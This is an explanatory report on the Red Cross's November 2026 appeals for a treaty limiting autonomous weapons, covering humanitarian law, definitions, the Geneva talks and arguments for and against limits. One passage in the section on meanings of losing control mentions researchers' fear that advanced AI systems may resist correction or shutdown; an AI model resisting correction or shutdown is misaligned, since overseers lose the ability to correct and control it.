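# The Red Cross warning of November 2026 on AI weapons and human control

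## Autonomous weapons and the rules of war: the background

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Armed forces have used simple ones, such as landmines, for generations. Newer ones include guns that shoot down missiles and drones that search an area for targets. Governments have discussed since 2014 whether such weapons need their own treaty, but have not agreed on one. In November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based body that promotes the laws of war and aids people in armed conflict, pressed them to act. It did so in a statement of 18 November, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), and in a speech to the UN Security Council on 24 November. The ICRC is concerned about human control, meaning the ability of a weapon's users to foresee, limit and stop its effects. States disagree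 about how much of that control the law already requires.

### Why the ICRC speaks on the laws of war

The ICRC was founded in 1863 to carry out two proposals by Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who had seen the aftermath of the battle of Solferino: relief societies in every country, and a treaty to protect the wounded. States adopted that treaty, the first Geneva Convention, in 1864, on the ICRC's initiative. In *Our mandate and mission*, the ICRC says it has urged governments ever since to adapt the law to new means and methods of warfare, so a warning about a new class of weapon is part of its usual work.

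The ICRC is legally a private association under the Swiss Civil Code, but states gave it a mandate through the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and later agreements. According to the ICRC's *About who we are*, this sets it apart from both UN agencies and non-governmental organisations. The statutes of the ICRC (2025) include among its tasks working for the "faithful application" of international humanitarian law, the formal name for the laws of war, which govern whom and what a fighting party may attack, and how. The ICRC also counts clarifying and developing that law as part of its job.

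None of this lets the ICRC make law. Governments and military lawyers take its reading of what the Geneva Conventions already require seriously, but they can and do disagree with it. Its calls for a new treaty are proposals. These interpretations and proposals are easy to confuse in its writing on autonomous weapons, because it derives most of its proposals from rules it believes states have already accepted.

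### Three rules for attacks

The most relevant rules are distinction, proportionality and precautions. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets them out most fully. More than three-quarters of states have joined it. The United States and Israel have not, but the core of all three rules is also customary law, which comes from the general practice of states and binds even those that have not joined the protocol.

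Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object's status can change with its use. Suppose an army requisitions a civilian lorry to carry soldiers to the front. The lorry is a lawful target while it does that work. Once the owner has it back and is using it to deliver vegetables, it is a civilian object again, although it looks the same from the air.

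Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are likely to be harmed. The rule forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. An enemy supply truck parked beside a crowded market is a military objective, but bombing it would be unlawful if the bomb would probably kill dozens of shoppers. The attacker must make this comparison before the attack, based on what is reasonably foreseeable, so the actual harm to civilians does not by itself determine whether the attack was lawful.

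Precautions are practical steps to reduce harm to civilians, such as checking that the target is what it seems, choosing a suitable weapon and moment, and giving warning where circumstances allow. They also include doing what is feasible to suspend or cancel a strike that would be disproportionate, for example when a bus full of civilians drives onto a bridge that a crew is about to hit because enemy troops use it. This duty continues while the attack is under way, so orders given in advance are not enough on their own.

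All three require judgements about a particular target in particular circumstances, and the law requires people to make those judgements. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to make them earlier, and with less information, than a soldier aiming a rifle at a person in the sights.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an ICRC position paper first issued in October 2025, gives the fullest statement of the definition, which depends on what the weapon does after activation. Its sensors detect something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, movement, weight or a radar signal. The system compares the reading with a "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing it is meant to hit, and fires if the two match. The user chose or accepted the profile and decided when and where to switch the weapon on,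 but did not choose the specific object or person that triggers the strike and often will not know exactly when or where it will happen.

Artificial intelligence is not part of that test. The close-in weapon system on many warships is a fast-firing gun coupled to a radar, the last defence against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, the radar detects an approaching object, a computer checks its speed and course against fixed criteria, and the gun fires if the object meets them. The mode exists because a missile skimming the sea leaves the crew only seconds to react. The US Navy's version, Phalanx, entered service in 1980 and needed no machine learning to do this, but it is still an autonomous weapon. A landmine is one too, though its target profile may be only a certain weight on a plate; the ICRC calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. Its other examples include active protection systems,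 which many armies fit to tanks to destroy incoming rockets, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it.

The definition is so broad that it covers both a defensive gun on a ship and a drone hunting vehicles in a town, which raise very different worries. The ICRC acknowledges this difference in its account of present practice. Mines aside, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present. Many of the systems are fixed in place, and a human operator watches nearly all of them in real time and can intervene. The ICRC is concerned about a drift away from those conditions, towards more kinds of target and more mobile weapons.

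The ICRC holds that a human always takes the decision to launch an autonomous weapon and remains answerable for it, and it rejects some advocates' description of the machine as deciding to attack. In its view, the difficulty is how much that human can know at the time. If a commander activates a weapon that will strike troop carriers of a certain shape, and civilian vehicles of a similar shape are likely to pass through the area, the commander has to take those vehicles into account before switching it on. The longer the weapon stays active and the wider the area it covers, the more such possibilities the commander has to consider.

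### Three systems that fall outside the definition

News coverage often uses the word "drone" for weapons with different degrees of human control, which hides the distinctions that matter most. The ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) on drones uses the term for armed aircraft that people pilot remotely. The operator, who may be thousands of kilometres away, sees the target through a camera and chooses to strike it. The operator may make a terrible mistake, but the drone is not an autonomous weapon because a person chose that specific target at the time of the strike.

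A drone that homes in on a target is a harder case. The operator marks a tank on the screen, and software then steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The ICRC does not count this as an autonomous weapon either, because its definition excludes autonomy in navigation or in "locking on" to a target that someone has already defined. But if the software loses the first tank behind a row of trees and locks on to a second one that the operator never saw, the software has selected the target. The same model of drone may have one mode that only follows the operator's target and another that can select a new one, so knowing which drone hit a vehicle does not establish whether a person chose the vehicle.

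The third case is a decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks targets while a person formally decides on each attack. It might combine phone records, drone footage and intercepted messages to produce a list of buildings or names. The ICRC treats this software separately from autonomous weapons because it does not fire anything. *Frequently asked questions*, the ICRC's document on military AI, still lists these systems as a concern because their output can be unreliable and people may rely on it too much. An officer formally decides on an attack whether they study the evidence for an hour or approve a suggestion in a few seconds. The definition does not distinguish between the two, so a rule limited to autonomous weapons would cover neither.

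### What machine learning adds

Autonomous weapons are decades old, but AI changes them, mainly in how the target profile is created.

Engineers write down the firing criteria for a gun like Phalanx, so another engineer can read them and work out what will set it off, including the mistakes it is liable to make, such as firing on a friendly aircraft that approaches too fast on the wrong course. With machine learning, nobody writes the criteria. To build a system that recognises tanks, developers collect many thousands of pictures, label which ones contain a tank, and run a program that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's answers match the labels. The finished system may work very well, but the criteria it has learned are spread across those numbers, and an engineer cannot read them and say in plain terms what the system will respond to.

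Developers therefore rely on testing. They run the system on pictures that were not used in training and count the errors. The result is informative about similar pictures, but much less so about others. If nearly all the training pictures showed tanks on dry ground in summer, the error rate may be tiny in summer but unknown in snow, or when a crew has draped its tank in netting, or when a farmer drives past with a long metal boom on the tractor. The system will usually still give an answer in such cases, and may assign it high confidence. Unfamiliar conditions arise all the time in war, and an enemy has every reason to create them on purpose. The ICRC describes AI systems as particularly vulnerable to failure where opponents try to deceive them or tamper with their data.

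A system that keeps learning after activation may stop behaving as it did when the army tested it. The ICRC regards this as an aggravated form of what it calls the "black-box" challenge. Parties to Additional Protocol I must review whether any new weapon is lawful, and the ICRC holds that a state must repeat this review if learning changes how the weapon selects targets. A developer can avoid this by fixing the system's parameters before the weapon goes into use, but that does not solve the problems caused by snow or netting. Swarms, in which many drones react to one another, may behave in ways that tests of a single drone would not reveal, and a commander can know at best how likely a given behavior is.

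Machine learning can also make a weapon more selective. A landmine's pressure plate cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, while a camera with a well-trained recogniser sometimes can. So it would be wrong to judge how dangerous weapons are by how much AI they contain. A mine's trigger is entirely predictable, but its user cannot predict who will step on it. A learned system may discriminate far better on average and still fail in a way its user could not have anticipated.

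### Where states discuss the weapons

The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unjustifiable suffering or affect civilians indiscriminately. The convention contains general provisions, while the bans and limits are in its protocols, which states negotiate one at a time and join separately. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists five protocols, covering weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after fighting. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties* lists 128 parties to the convention as of March 2025, but only 99 to the protocol on leftover explosives. Any party may propose a further protocol, so a treaty on autonomous weapons could take that form. A Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all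 parties despite its name, has been discussing the subject since 2017.

The CCW works by consensus. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) explains that consensus exists when no state formally objects, and that a state may let a text through while placing its reservations on the record. The advantage is that countries are more likely to respect rules they have accepted, which matters a good deal when those countries have the largest armies. But one objection is enough to stop a decision, and critics say this amounts to a veto. In November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers, so the parties had to hold their annual meeting informally, according to *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024), a report for a disarmament campaign group.

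The practice of deciding by consensus has a weaker basis in the convention than its effects suggest. In *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), a policy brief from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, political scientist Elvira Rosert traces the practice to 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote, and argues that the parties could change it. The expert group's mandate, however, reproduced in CCW (2025), explicitly requires it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus".

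The Security Council in New York has fifteen members and can take decisions that bind every UN member, but an open debate there is only a public meeting on a set theme. States outside the Council may also ask to speak, as may guests such as the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric. Speakers put their positions on the record but do not negotiate a treaty, which would still have to come from talks in Geneva, the UN General Assembly or a separate conference of willing states.

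## What the Red Cross said in November 2026

The ICRC spoke out on autonomous weapons at least five times between 12 and 24 November 2026, mostly in the days around the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. The parties hold such a conference about every five years to decide what the convention's bodies will do next. The ICRC wanted them to agree on a negotiating mandate, a decision that sets what negotiators may work on, their deadline and the result they should aim for. Without one, governments could keep discussing a treaty under the CCW but could not start negotiating it there.

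### Before, during and after the Geneva conference

On 12 November, four days before the conference, the ICRC published an appeal in which its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, urged governments to "ensure the future of warfare is not handed over to machines". In this wording, governments would be the ones handing it over, and they can decline to. The ICRC had made the same point a month earlier in the title of a post on its law and policy blog, *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026).

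The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the ICRC's request when the conference opened. In a video message to delegates from more than 120 states, he asked them to move towards negotiating a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" and to prevent the use and spread of "these merciless weapons", according to *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026), a UN News report republished by Global Issues.

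In a statement on 18 November, the third day of the talks, the ICRC told states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude nominal control, as when an operator presses a button without knowing what the weapon is likely to hit. States have never agreed on how much an operator must know, or how much power to intervene they must have, for control to be meaningful, so two governments can both endorse the phrase with very different weapons in mind.

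On Friday 20 November, the ICRC published its reaction to the result of the conference, which it updated the next day. It regretted that the parties had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it. The delegates did agree to go on discussing regulation for another two years. About 100 countries had pushed for negotiations, according to *Security Council LIVE* (2026), which Global Issues published from UN News. The press described the outcome more bluntly than the ICRC did. Euronews reported in *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) that Russia had held up the effort, and Deen (2026) titled an article *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

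Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, told the Guardian after the talks that if governments leave autonomous weapons unregulated, it will be "much more difficult to put the genie back in the ...". She said the ICRC wants a treaty with "red lines that should never be crossed", and that its proposal is "not about banning all autonomous weapon systems". The ICRC would ban those that target people and restrict the others so that they behave predictably.

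Many readers learned of these remarks from *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's story in the Pakistani newspaper The News International. The phrase "impossible to control" is the headline writer's, and does not appear in Droege's quoted remarks or in the titles of the ICRC's own November statements. Droege said it would be "much more difficult" to regulate the weapons later, and was not talking about whether soldiers will be able to operate them. The newspaper's statement that governments are "running out of time" is also a paraphrase, but a fair one, since both Droege and Spoljaric warned about the consequences of delay.

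### The Security Council debate of 24 November

Spoljaric took the warning to New York the following Tuesday, when the Security Council, under Latvia's monthly presidency, held a high-level open debate on "Conflict Resolution in an Era of Rapid Technological Change". The ICRC used the speech's title to state Spoljaric's message that the conduct of hostilities must never pass "beyond the limits of human control", whatever the weapon, technology or method of war.

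*U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons* (Deeb, 2026), from the Syrian state news agency, gives the fullest press account of the speech. Spoljaric warned that the world was nearing a point where machines would increasingly decide whether people live or die. Spoljaric argued that governments must set and enforce limits on the use of technology in war, because technology does not limit its own use. Spoljaric also urged them to act immediately, since delay could let these capabilities spread and become harder to control. Deeb paraphrased the speech rather than quoting it, so the account is more reliable for its substance than for its exact wording.

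In the speech, Spoljaric went beyond the Geneva statements by warning that decision-support systems could generate large numbers of targeting decisions that violate international humanitarian law. A treaty confined to autonomous weapons would not cover these systems, so it would address only part of what worries the ICRC. The title also uses the phrase "technology or method", which is broader than "weapon". Spoljaric added that technology companies share the responsibility for making battlefields safer for civilians.

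Much of Guterres's speech in the same debate covered disinformation, a race between companies and states to develop AI, and the concentration of AI in a few countries. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also told the Council that current conflicts had become testing grounds for AI-enabled targeting, and that armed groups as well as states could obtain these capabilities. He called the possible use of AI in nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe". He argued that AI must not erode human control over the decision to kill or give anyone "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability", and again asked states to start urgent negotiations on a treaty.

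Guterres used more sweeping language than the ICRC. "Killer robots must have no place in our future", he told the ambassadors, according to Global Issues, and Deeb took him to be asking for a treaty banning all lethal autonomous weapons. But in the message to Geneva eight days earlier, Guterres had asked for prohibitions and restrictions, which is close to Droege's position. The difference may depend on which weapons a speaker has in mind. "Killer robots" suggests machines that hunt people, and the ICRC wants to ban those too. It does not propose to ban a ship's anti-missile gun, which the phrase does not obviously describe.

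India, one of the largest military powers, called at the debate for a responsible approach to AI in conflict, with human oversight, international law and respect for national sovereignty remaining central, according to News Today's *India calls for human oversight as AI reshapes modern warfare* (2026). Its ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, also said that analytical tools and satellite imagery could help the UN anticipate crises, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). Such support for human oversight is weak evidence that states are close to an agreement, because a government can say all of this and still oppose a treaty. The term "human oversight" doesn't specify how much a person must know about an attack or who would check, and a government can cite sovereignty as a reason to leave those questions to national authorities.

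The Council was also unlikely to rescue the Geneva effort, because Russia is a permanent member and can veto its decisions. But the Council has begun to give the subject more regular attention. An informal expert group of its members on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November, the same day as the ICRC's statement in Geneva.

### From the appeal of 2023 to the appeal of 2026

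The ICRC had taken all of these positions before. On 5 October 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric jointly asked governments to negotiate a treaty with specific prohibitions and restrictions, and to conclude it by 2026. The heads of the UN and the ICRC rarely make joint demands of this kind, because the ICRC guards its independence closely. Droege later made the same case to the Security Council, at a debate on AI and international security. The text of that speech, the ICRC's *UN Security Council*, bases the argument on 160 years in which ICRC delegates had seen first-hand what new weapons do, rather than what their developers claimed or hoped they would do.

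Guterres and Spoljaric made their second joint appeal on 25 August 2026, with the deadline four months away and no negotiations under way. They renewed their call "with even greater urgency". According to Al-Monitor (2026), they wrote that their "fundamental concerns remain unchanged" but "the risks have intensified". The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) summarised their two main reasons. The gap between what the technology can do and what the rules cover had widened, and armed forces were using advanced tools in ways that put civilians and civilian infrastructure at greater risk.

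The moral language also became more urgent. In 2023 the two leaders had described the autonomous targeting of people as a line that humanity must not cross. In 2026 they wrote that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", a phrase also at the top of The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Guterres and Spoljaric presumably meant newer weapons that search for and recognise people. On the broadest reading, armies crossed the line long ago, because anti-personnel mines already strike people whom nobody chose.

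By then the two leaders were asking governments for less. The 2023 appeal set a 2026 deadline for finishing a treaty, but by 20 November 2026 the ICRC was regretting that states had not agreed to begin negotiating one. Governments did not do what the two leaders asked, but this does not show that the deadline was the right one or that a treaty becomes unattainable after 2026. Neither appeal was based on a calculation of when it would be too late.

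Short news reports tend not to distinguish between banning some autonomous weapons and banning all of them. The Brussels Times, for instance, quoted the request for "prohibitions and restrictions" but described the 2023 appeal as a call to ban autonomous weapon systems by 2026. The ICRC is not asking for a total ban, so a government that opposes one does not necessarily disagree with the ICRC.

### Two meanings of losing control

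The November statements contain two different worries about control.

One problem concerns the commander who uses a weapon. Suppose a unit releases a drone that will dive on any armoured vehicle it recognises within a ten-kilometre square over the next forty minutes. After twenty minutes, the enemy column has left and a convoy of armoured ambulances is crossing the area. The drone is working as designed, but the commander did not foresee the ambulances and, because jamming has cut the radio link, cannot narrow the search or call the drone back. The ICRC's phrases about human control over "the use of force" and "the conduct of hostilities" are about this loss of control.

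The other worry is that governments will lose control because so many armies and armed groups will have autonomous weapons that no agreement could realistically restrain who holds them or how they are used. Droege's image of the genie refers to this, as does the warning, in Deeb's account of the Council speech, that delay could let the capabilities become widespread. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and small drones use many parts that anyone can buy. UN News said in its briefing for the debate that AI and other new technologies now spread around the world in months, not decades.

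A commander's loss of control over a weapon and the weapon's spread are separate worries, and a weapon can raise one without the other. A soldier with an assault rifle decides on every shot, yet governments have largely lost control over who owns assault rifles. A single navy might own a swarm of drones whose behaviour its officers cannot predict, and other governments could still stop such swarms from spreading. Limits on targets, on the area searched and on the time a weapon stays active would help a commander keep control, while slowing the spread would take export controls or a ban on making the weapons. The ICRC's proposed treaty is mostly about the commander's control, but the ICRC wants it soon mainly because of the weapons' spread.

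The two could also reinforce each other. If an army expects its enemy to field drones that choose targets in a fraction of a second, it has a reason to stop waiting for its own operators to approve each strike. Wide ownership would then weaken the commander's control even in armies that would prefer to keep it. This pressure is stronger where speed matters more, so it is very high for a ship under missile attack and much lower for a planned strike on a building.

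Neither worry involves machines rebelling against people. A soldier cannot control a landmine after burying it, even though the mine has not disobeyed. Some AI researchers do fear that advanced systems may one day resist attempts to correct them or shut them down, and readers may think of this when they see "impossible to control" in a headline. That is a separate question, and the ICRC's warning would stand even if AI systems never resisted. The ICRC has not always made this distinction clear. Its appeal of 12 November refers to warfare "handed over to machines", although in its position paper people make every decision to launch. The position paper is the better guide to the ICRC's view of the law.

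### Four claims to test

Much of what Spoljaric, Droege and Guterres said consisted of appeals and moral judgements. Battlefield reports cannot establish whether it is wrong for a machine to target a human being, but the warning also depends on four claims about the weapons and the law, which can be tested with evidence and argument.

Armed forces are already using autonomous weapons. Deen linked the demand for a treaty to the growing use of these weapons, especially drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars, and The News International wrote that "AI-assisted" weapons had been used in Ukraine and Gaza. By the ICRC's definition, armed forces have used autonomous weapons for decades, because the definition includes mines and ship-defence guns. The narrower claim that matters for the warning is that weapons have selected and struck people or moving vehicles, where civilians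 may be present, without a person choosing the target. The label "AI-assisted" does not establish this, since it also fits homing drones and decision-support systems. To confirm it, investigators would need to know what the software did in a particular strike.

In arguing for limits, the ICRC also assumes that users of autonomous weapons cannot reliably foresee or limit their effects. This is unlikely to be true of every such weapon, and the ICRC accepts as much by proposing to restrict some instead of banning them. A ship's anti-missile gun, for example, is fairly predictable in open sea. So the claim has to be about certain weapons in certain surroundings, and "reliably" needs a standard of comparison, because artillery crews and pilots hit the wrong things too. A fair test would compare an autonomous weapon with whatever the same force would otherwise have used. Where a person supervises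 the weapon, the test would also measure how often that person notices a mistake in time to stop it.

The ICRC also says that existing law is not enough, although it argues that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already bind anyone who uses an autonomous weapon. The two positions are compatible, because a rule can forbid indiscriminate attacks without specifying how long a drone may search for targets unsupervised or how much a commander should know before launching it. A government could accept that these weapons are in use, and that some of them are unpredictable, and still reject a treaty. It could answer that using an unpredictable weapon among civilians is already unlawful and that states should apply the law they have. The disagreement is partly about what the present rules mean and partly about whether more precise ones would change what armies do.

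Finally, Droege and Spoljaric both warned that rules will be much harder to make later. Their forecast depends on the weapons spreading. As more governments acquire them, more owners have to agree to a treaty, and an army that has built its plans and budgets around a weapon gives up more by renouncing it. Rules could also become easier to make. Visible harm to civilians can create pressure for a ban that warnings cannot, and generals may find it easier to give up a weapon once they have learned that it is less useful than they hoped. Earlier weapons treaties offer the best evidence on which effect is stronger. The delegates in Geneva have given themselves two more years of discussion, so the most important question is whether an agreement they could not reach in November 2026 will be even harder to reach by the end of 2028.

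## The legal and moral case for limits, and the case against

The ICRC proposes that states ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. It first proposed this in 2021, and ICRC (2022), a reprint of that position, already lists most of the limits it wants today. Governments that oppose a treaty mostly reply that the laws of war already forbid the abuses it would prevent. This argument is much stronger against some parts of the proposal than others.

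### Two bans and a set of limits

The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (March 2024) contains draft treaty wording. Under one proposed ban, an autonomous weapon would be legal only if its users could understand, predict and explain how it works in normal conditions, especially what will make it fire, and could also predict and limit its effects. States could not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use a weapon that failed either test. A weapon that passes both tests in a desert would still fall under the ban if an army used it somewhere it fails them, such as a busy port.

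The other ban covers autonomous weapons that target people. It would outlaw any weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording follows the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which leaves anti-vehicle mines legal. Because the ban depends on what triggers the weapon, a munition that searches for tanks would fall outside it, even though it will kill the crew of any tank it hits.

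For every other autonomous weapon, the ICRC wants these limits:

- It may strike only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships, military radars and missiles.
- It may stay active only for a limited time and within a limited area.
- It may make only a limited number of strikes.
- Armies may use it only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise it, step in and switch it off in time. Where that is not feasible, it must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

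The ICRC gives no figures for time, area or number of strikes, so negotiators would have to supply them or leave them to commanders. Its wording on civilians has also varied. Under the 2024 draft, armies should avoid "concentrations of civilians", while the later position paper would confine the weapons to places with no civilians. An army that used them on farmland with a few scattered houses could comply with the 2024 draft and still break the position paper's stricter rule.

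Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would rule out many targets that are lawful today. An object can become a military objective through its nature, location, use or purpose, meaning the enemy's intended use of it. A tank will almost certainly still be a lawful target in an hour, but a hotel is a target only while troops are staying in it, and a bridge may be one only because enemy forces are about to cross. A sensor profile cannot capture facts like these. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that targets utility trucks because enemy soldiers have taken some over. It could easily hit civilians fleeing in trucks of the same shape.

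The draft before the Geneva expert group in August 2026 did not contain this limit, which earlier versions had included, or the ban on targeting people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to add both, although the ICRC was willing to start negotiations from the draft as it stood.

### Judging every strike in advance

Most of the limits follow from the premise that people must make the legal judgements about an attack. Additional Protocol I addresses several of its rules to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC holds that only humans can fill that role.

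An autonomous weapon may strike hours after anyone last touched it, and may strike several times. States disagree about whether several strikes count as one attack or many, and about when an attack begins. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody can make a legal judgement about the strike after that point. It cites the CCW's protocol on mines, under which several rules for attacks apply from the moment a soldier lays a mine.

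On this view, a commander has to judge every strike the weapon might make before switching it on. A commander might manage this for a stretch of open water over ten minutes, but nobody could do it for a city over two days. Limits on targets, time, area and number of strikes keep the possible strikes few enough for a person to judge.

The ICRC compares using a weapon without knowing what will set it off to firing blind. It expects the ban on unpredictable weapons to cover those that keep learning after activation, as well as some swarms.

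Gunners also work with probabilities, so uncertainty alone cannot be the problem. A crew firing an unguided shell knows only that it will probably land within a certain distance of the aiming point. But the crew knows that distance from thousands of test firings, and the errors cluster around a place that a person chose. The errors of a machine-learned recognition system may instead cluster around a kind of object or weather that nobody tested. In a narrow setting, some learned systems might reach the "reasonable degree of certainty" that the ICRC asks for, so the ban would not obviously exclude all of them.

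A more basic reply is that the law requires a result and leaves the means open. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes Tim McFarland of the University of Queensland, who finds no rule of humanitarian law that necessarily excludes some reliance on machines. The ICRC also accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks. But it insists that a person must decide whether the machine is good enough for the attack in question, so the disagreement is about how much that person has to know.

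### What the law already forbids

The ICRC says much of its first ban is already law. Customary law forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, and weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. It also forbids using an otherwise lawful weapon in a way that prevents it from being directed or its effects from being limited. So the ICRC already considers it illegal to release a weapon that targets troop carriers where civilian vehicles are likely to trigger it.

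Opponents of a treaty ask why states should rewrite a rule that already exists. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes a prevailing consensus among states that existing law applies whatever the technology. The institute's *The Law and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapons systems) goes further and attributes calls for new rules to a misunderstanding of how the law has long applied to automated weapons such as mines. Mines are an awkward example for opponents of a treaty, though, because states found the general rules insufficient for mines and wrote special ones.

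In Geneva, the United States has made the fullest case against limits, which the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) sets out. The United States argues that existing law already requires human judgement on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that a fixed standard of control could hold back forces whose enemies do not follow one. It also argues that people remain responsible throughout, from those who design a system to those who use it.

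This is a good reply to the ban on unpredictable weapons, because the ban would give a state that already accepts the ICRC's reading little more than a clearer statement of it. Clarity does have some value. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that Guterres and Spoljaric noted in August that even arms manufacturers want the legal position made clearer, presumably so that they know whether armies may use a design before spending money on it. The ban would also apply to development and production, whereas the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions regulate attacks.

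This argument is much weaker against the proposed ban on targeting people and the proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC says it wants these rules added to existing law, so an opponent has to show that they would be unnecessary or harmful, not just that the law doesn't already contain them.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Opponents also point out that lawyers already examine weapons before soldiers receive them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected uses, and can reject it or approve it with conditions, such as use only at sea. A professor of international law at Reading argues that these reviews can also help commanders learn how to use complex technologies such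 as AI lawfully (Buchan, 2026).

The ICRC agrees that a rigorous review should already produce many of the limits it proposes. A reviewer who cannot determine what will make a weapon fire has no basis for clearing it. But each state reviews its own weapons under its own reading of the law, and Article 36 does not oblige it to publish the result. Lawyers in two countries could examine the same drone in good faith and reach opposite conclusions because their governments disagree about what the rules require. The proposed treaty is an attempt to agree on a common standard for these reviews.

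### How much control is enough

The United States and others also object that "meaningful human control" is too vague to be a legal rule. In March 2026 the US delegation in Geneva rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argues that the right amount of human involvement varies. A system that defends a base against incoming drones may need less minute-to-minute involvement than a munition circling over a city.

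This is a fair complaint about the slogan, but the ICRC's draft does not depend on the slogan. In its 2024 submission, the ICRC says that human control should guide the drafting and interpretation of a treaty even if the text never explicitly requires it. The operative rules cover kinds of target, hours, areas and off switches, most of which a court or military inspector could check. The approach goes back to a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* explains that the report divided control into three practical types, the first being limits on how the weapon is used, such as what it may target.

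"Sufficiently" predictable and "to the maximum extent feasible" still leave a lot to judgement, and an army that wants a fast weapon could say that supervising it is not feasible. The ICRC's partial answer is that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions. If another available weapon would let a person stop the strike in time, the law may require the army to use that one. The American wording is no more exact, and neither is the present rule against "excessive" civilian harm, which armies apply every day.

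### People as targets

The legal case for banning weapons that target people rests on how quickly a person's status can change. Soldiers are lawful targets until they surrender or until wounds or sickness leave them defenceless. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC gives the example of a man who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he means to sell them for his own gain, but not if he is taking them to the enemy, even though a camera would record the same movements in both cases.

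Surrender is just as hard to recognise. No gesture has an agreed meaning everywhere. Belgium and France understand a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States understand it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to raise both hands may look much like one lifting the rifle to fire. The ICRC adds that if an army released swarms of weapons that could not recognise these signs, it might break the old rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

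The ICRC concludes that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a "significant risk" of violations, but it does not say that every use would be illegal. A critic can reasonably reply that the law allows artillery, even though a shell that lands in a trench does not spare the wounded either. The ICRC would have to answer that a gunner attacks a known position at a known time on the latest information, whereas the autonomous weapon picks out individuals one by one, later, when some may have given up. That difference is real, but it gets smaller as the weapon's active period gets shorter, and it is slight for a weapon that is active for thirty seconds over a trench under assault.

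The ICRC also has reasons that do not depend on how the weapon performs in battle. A machine that attacks people is useful to police forces, armed groups and criminals, while one that attacks only tanks is of little use for repression. Under human rights law, police may use force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary, and matching a target profile cannot show that either condition is met.

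### The responsibility gap

Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a bus full of civilians. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that there may be nobody it is fair to blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the system would sometimes make mistakes. The commander did not choose the bus and may have been unable to foresee that the weapon would. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Philosophers call this lack of anyone to blame the responsibility gap. Sparrow thought that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons. GIGA (2026), a paper from a research institute in Hamburg, finds the same problem in present wars, with accountability spread across programmers, commanders and manufacturers.

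The United States replies that the people involved always remain responsible, since commanders set the terms of the mission, operators watch over it and lawyers review the weapon beforehand. The ICRC takes a similar legal view, holding that people remain accountable for every attack they launch. Its position paper leaves the problem of accountability aside, and the proposed rules do not depend on Sparrow being right.

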